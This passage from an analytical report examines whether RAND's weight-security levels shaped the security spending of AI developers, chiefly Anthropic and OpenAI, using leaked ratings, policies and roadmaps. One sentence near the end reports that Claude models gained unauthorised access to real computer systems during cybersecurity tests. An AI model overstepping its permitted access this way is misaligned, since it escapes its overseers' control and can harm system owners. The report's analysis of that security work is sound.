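|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | ISO 14001, compared with Responsible Care | Readability to regulators | Auditors can count controls more easily than they can judge whether a state would get in |
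| Penalties | Nuclear operators, and Chinese firms with demanding customers | Readability to regulators | Most customers don't ask about weights |
| A public record of conduct | Share buybacks after 2003 | Borrowed authority, if critics use the record | A detailed record would help thieves |
| Insiders with power | Boards that could stand up to the chief executive | A shared security profession | Security staff need cooperation from researchers who are in a race |
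| A technical reason to adopt | Early adopters of civil service and hospital reforms | RAND's scale as the best tool available | Developers wanted to protect weights before the scale existed |
| Time to change daily work | Hospitals with substantive adoption | A shared security profession | New models may arrive before new habits settle |

Making standards easier to draft doesn't supply any of these conditions. Coordination creates demand for outside checks but doesn't provide them. The nuclear institute is the best precedent for developers who want to build such checks themselves, but its members answered to a regulator and didn't compete to build the most capable reactor.

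The strength of the evidence also varies a lot between conditions. Outside checks and penalties have the most support, although no experiment has isolated the effect of either. The case for internal champions rests partly on evidence about boards, which, unlike most security chiefs, can overrule a chief executive.

The chemical industry is probably too pessimistic a guide to the lower security levels, because pollution mostly harms other people, while developers have selfish reasons to protect their weights. The comparison is more useful at SL4 and SL5, where the developer would pay most of the cost of preventing a theft but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public.

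Angst and colleagues expected hospitals with fewer resources to choose symbolic adoption because they couldn't afford substantive adoption. The richest AI developers can afford most controls, so their wealth is a weaker clue to whether their adoption is sincere than a small hospital's would be.

Researchers will also struggle to repeat any of these studies on AI developers. King and Lenox had thousands of facilities and a public register of emissions, and they still wrote that such research would be "almost impossible" in many industries. If six of twelve developers adopted RAND's levels and doing so halved their yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%, the adopters would suffer 1.5 thefts on average over five years and the others 3. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small, even if every company detected and reported every theft.

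## Security measures and spending since the levels were adopted

The public record of what AI developers have done to protect their model weights contains much less information than the registers of emissions and share purchases that researchers used in other industries. It consists of company statements, outside judgements and leaks to reporters. Anthropic has clearly done a lot of security work, but neither it nor OpenAI seems to have reached SL4, and both companies would probably have done most of their security work without RAND's vocabulary.

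### The December 2026 ratings

The only reported ratings on RAND's scale come from a leak. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. Reuters said it could not verify this and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post).

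Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their systems, gave much the same judgement. Faisal quotes her as saying that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That makes the ratings less certain but not necessarily too harsh, because an assessor without that access may miss flaws in the company's defences as well as defences it keeps secret.

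Anthropic's account of its security also supports the ratings. According to Faisal, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025. It treated two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that break in through a chain of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

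Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than most company statements because it is unflattering and Anthropic could see its own systems. Excluding those state attackers makes a claim to SL4 hard to sustain. Excluding sophisticated insiders also casts some doubt on SL3, since RAND's OC3 class includes insiders. But RAND's example is a disgruntled employee, who may not be very sophisticated. From this admission alone, a reader might well have guessed "at or just below SL3". The remark about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their networks either.

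A company at SL3 depends partly on leading states choosing other targets for its security, and OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming more attractive to attack. Vidhi Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that US officials revealed both companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards.

The ratings are a poor guide to how much either company has spent, though, because attackers are improving as well. On the day of the leak, the *New York Times* reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI tool called Artex to breach networks at the CIA and FBI. If such tools let a team with $1 million do what used to take $10 million, a developer that could stop the $1 million team in 2024 would need defences close to the old SL4 just to stay at SL3. It could spend heavily for years without its rating changing.

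### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are the best-documented security work by any of these developers, though nearly all the documentation is Anthropic's own. In October 2024, five months after RAND's final report, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the controls it planned:

- Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a hardware device, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.
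- Researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights.
- An insider threat programme would encourage staff to report risks.
- Fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.
- Specialists would sweep the offices for listening devices, and outside experts would simulate attacks by insiders and through suppliers' software.

The restricted tools, the insider programme and the outside attackers have counterparts among RAND's SL3 measures. RAND's report may have influenced the plan, but Anthropic wrote that many of the measures were already in place. Anthropic named ISO 27001 as the standard for overseeing its security programme.

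Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights.

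Such limits on outbound data work because model weights are large. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives a security team time to notice. RAND lists a hardware version of this control at SL4. Anthropic called its own version preliminary, so it doesn't show that the company was near SL4. It is still a good sign of substantive effort, because few customers would have asked for it. Anthropic built it under its own ASL-3 label, nine months before "RAND SL4" entered the company's policy. RAND's research may have suggested the idea, but Anthropic didn't need to state its goals in RAND's terms to act on it.

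Holden Karnofsky, an insider giving his personal view, recalls that Anthropic probably met the looser reading of ASL-3, which didn't require protection against technically sophisticated employees, even without one of its main new controls. If so, Anthropic built more than its policy strictly required.

However, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made that looser reading official by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic changed the policy openly and before the standard applied, so this isn't decoupling. But the change makes "Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard" a weaker claim than it would have been two weeks earlier.

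### Security goals with dates

Anthropic now publishes dated security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its 2026 policy requires. The main goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, to make it much harder to compromise its model weights or training. Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Outsiders will be able to see whether Anthropic claims success in July 2027, but will have difficulty judging what it achieved.

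A second goal concerns what Anthropic calls "moonshot" security research. One project was to test how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which archives old goals, shows how the project changed.

| Date of the entry | Target date | What Anthropic aimed for or reported |
|---|---|---|
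| 19 February 2026 | 1 April | Launch research projects, with a small simulation of a secure research environment as one candidate |
| 2 April 2026 | 15 May | List the components such an environment would need, and estimate costs and timelines |
| 5 May 2026 | 30 September | The same work, postponed so that staff could concentrate on general improvements |
| 19 October 2026 | Completed | Prototypes built and a list of controls drawn up, but little work on physical security |

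In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to see how much such environments would reduce productivity, and had begun to put some of the listed controls into production. It also planned to run trained models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal, which is generous because the original plan included physical security. On the same day, it added the physical security of data centres to its goals for 2027.

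Of the measures Anthropic has reported, the isolated network comes closest to RAND's higher levels, because SL5 calls for one. Anthropic's security staff had also contributed to the SL5 draft standard published that March. But the network is a prototype, which costs much less than moving a company's daily research onto such a network.

Anthropic appears to have made less progress on confidential computing, which RAND called an urgent priority in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic's possible research projects still included a study of whether it could fully adopt confidential computing throughout a model's development, which suggests that it had not yet done so. Anthropic chose to do two other projects before that study.

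The second project Anthropic chose lets it check that an output came from a particular set of weights, so it can detect whether an attacker has altered a model. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic this way, and the system has already caught one harmless fault. RAND's levels grade protection against theft, so this work would do little for Anthropic's rating, and the company's fear of sabotage better explains the project.

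The roadmap is stronger than most safety frameworks because it sets deadlines and Anthropic reports when it misses them. It is weaker on outside checks. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will commission a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its security works. There is also no set penalty for missing a goal, and Anthropic calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments".

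### Six weeks without a new training run

Anthropic's training delay is the clearest case of a developer giving something up. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. He might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

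A six-week delay could put Anthropic behind rivals that keep training, though the loss may be limited because Anthropic can use the time for other research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who model the pace of AI progress, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. It is unclear how much of the delay was for security, because Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. Whether he is "satisfied" is his own judgement, and he could be satisfied without Anthropic reaching any particular RAND level.

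Much longer delays might be necessary for SL4. According to Vidhi Mehta, Rosen said that better security would require the companies to isolate their systems, strengthen controls on suppliers and restrict employees' access, which could slow the development of models. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND thanked her for help with the 2024 report, so she isn't a fully independent judge of its scale, but her complaint is about how much the companies spend relative to the dangers they describe.

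### Companies that disclose less

Other developers have published much less about their weight security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. One was to protect unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. Companies averaged 17% on this promise, their lowest score, compared with 52% across all eight. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

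The researchers scored what companies had disclosed, so a company could score zero because its security was weak or because it had not described its security publicly. Some secrecy is prudent, but Anthropic's 2024 plan shows that a developer can describe its controls in general terms without revealing details that would help an attacker. A company that discloses nothing prevents outsiders from checking whether it has kept its promise.

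OpenAI scored highest overall in that study, at 83%, and there is some evidence that it has also spent money on security. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its defences after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of using its models' outputs without permission. OpenAI restricted which employees could know about sensitive projects, kept some of its technology on computers with no internet connection, introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms and blocked unapproved outside connections. Several of these measures resemble RAND's, although OpenAI's framework does not mention any RAND level.

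OpenAI also began treating some of its models as "High" for biological risks in July 2025, and its framework calls for security controls at that threshold. Because the framework, as METR quoted it, doesn't specify an attacker, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reached the threshold with too little security. RAND's levels do specify attackers, so critics can identify the gap when a developer fails to meet them.

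Outsiders have also found faults in OpenAI's security. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Aalok Mehta (2026) judged that a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed deep flaws in frontier developers' security practices. A month later, participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Neither episode shows that anyone could have copied OpenAI's weights, which may sit behind further defences. Inviting people to find flaws is also a sign of effort to improve security.

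Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale in the most detail, but little information is available about its security. The leaked ratings reportedly covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google publishes no test results by level. Its level 3 and level 4 recommendations have not yet been tested, because it judged that Gemini 4 Argon fell short of its AI research thresholds.

### A threshold before the security to match

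Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. Once a developer crosses it, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

There are two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could observe, or expect, two years' worth of AI progress in one year, with automated research as a plausible main reason. If the resources behind a model, counting computing power and better algorithms, would normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

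*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared the threshold met in an amended securities filing, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

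METR had extensive access to non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic did not have the security to match the threshold. It had written in August that it did not protect against some state attackers, and according to the December leak its security was at or just below SL3. Its main programme of security improvements is not due until July 2027, almost eight months after it declared the threshold met. Anthropic had anticipated the problem, since its roadmap gave early 2027 as a plausible date for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. It expected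 to have achieved "most of" its goals by then, so the largest security goal could come later.

None of this breaks Anthropic's policy, because SL4 is its recommendation to the industry and not its plan for itself. The result might have been different under the policy it replaced in February, which had a broadly similar threshold for AI research, called for ASL-4 security against theft by states, and committed Anthropic not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Declaring the threshold met could then have forced Anthropic either to pause or to weaken its policy in public. Under the new policy, it could make the declaration without doing either. That makes it easier to be candid, and Karnofsky had complained about the pressure to conclude that models fell short of a threshold. But it also means that using RAND's term did not require Anthropic to do anything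 when the term first mattered.

Anthropic defines a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable", and any Risk Report covering such a model requires outside review if the public version is significantly redacted. It is unclear whether the November determination triggers this requirement, because Anthropic based it on expected progress, not on a finding that a particular model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could reasonably say that the requirement doesn't apply yet, though METR's access suggests that the company is willing to do more than the minimum.

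Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations. If it justifies continuing largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models, its board and oversight trust must explicitly approve the report. A frank statement of how far Anthropic is from SL4 would be the most useful result of RAND's terminology so far, because Anthropic and its critics would be judging its security on the same scale.

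Anthropic has not loosened the recommendation since it met the threshold. On 2 December, three weeks later, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. Three weeks is a short time, but Anthropic had amended its ASL-3 footnote only eight days before that standard applied, so the absence of a similar change is mildly reassuring.

### Whether the vocabulary caused the spending

A fair comparison would measure how much security improved at a company that cites RAND's levels and subtract the improvement at a similar company that doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI are about as similar a pair as the industry offers:

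effect = (Anthropic's level now − its level before) − (OpenAI's level now − its level before)

According to the leak, the two companies are now at about the same level, so the estimated effect is OpenAI's earlier level minus Anthropic's. The comparison therefore favours RAND's vocabulary only if Anthropic started out behind OpenAI, and the estimated effect is zero if they started level. Neither company has a public rating from before Anthropic adopted the term.

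This is weak evidence, because "at or just below SL3" could cover a difference of half a level and two companies are a very small sample. Anthropic also never promised to reach SL4, so it isn't a good test of the effect of a firm promise. Google would be a better test, but only if somebody published a rating of its security.

The order of events tells us somewhat more. The likely causes below are inferences from timing and from what the companies have said.

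| Date | Measure | Kind of evidence | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic plans ASL-3 controls | Company statement | Stronger models, under its own policy |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 | Company statement | A model that might help people make weapons |
| By July 2025 | OpenAI isolates some technology and restricts staff | Press report | Suspected copying by a competitor |
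| August 2026 | Anthropic improves its operational security | Company statement | Incidents during safety tests |
| September 2026 | Anthropic completes prototypes of isolated environments | Company statement | Fear of state attackers, perhaps RAND's levels |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays a training run | Company statement | Rapid progress in AI |

The first two measures came before Anthropic used RAND's term, and OpenAI introduced its own without using the term. The August 2026 changes followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security. They did not involve stolen weights, but a company embarrassed by one kind of security failure will often spend more on preventing others.

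A new control would be evidence of RAND's influence if it followed RAND's benchmarks closely and ordinary commercial fears wouldn't have prompted it. Only the isolated environments come close to this. But Anthropic set the research goal five days before the policy containing "RAND SL4" took effect. The two were parts of the same rewrite, so a growing concern about state attackers could have produced both. Government customers with secret data are another plausible reason to run models on separate networks, though there is little direct evidence that they have driven spending on weight security.

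The rising value of trade secrets can explain much of the new spending without any change in policy. Suppose a control costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing the weights by two percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $200 million, roughly the cost RAND reported for training Gemini Ultra, the control saves an average of $4 million a year and isn't worth buying. If a theft would cost $5 billion, the control saves an average of $100 million a year and is worth buying. A developer whose models have become that much more valuable will buy it whether or not its framework mentions RAND.

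Stronger models add to this pressure because they give attackers better tools and make a theft more dangerous to the public. Anthropic has the clearest record of a written commitment leading to security work against that danger, but the commitments that seem to have done so were based on its own standards and goals rather than RAND's levels. It tied ASL-3 to a model it wanted to release, and it says the roadmap's published goals help many departments work together. It did not tie "RAND SL4" to a release or a date.
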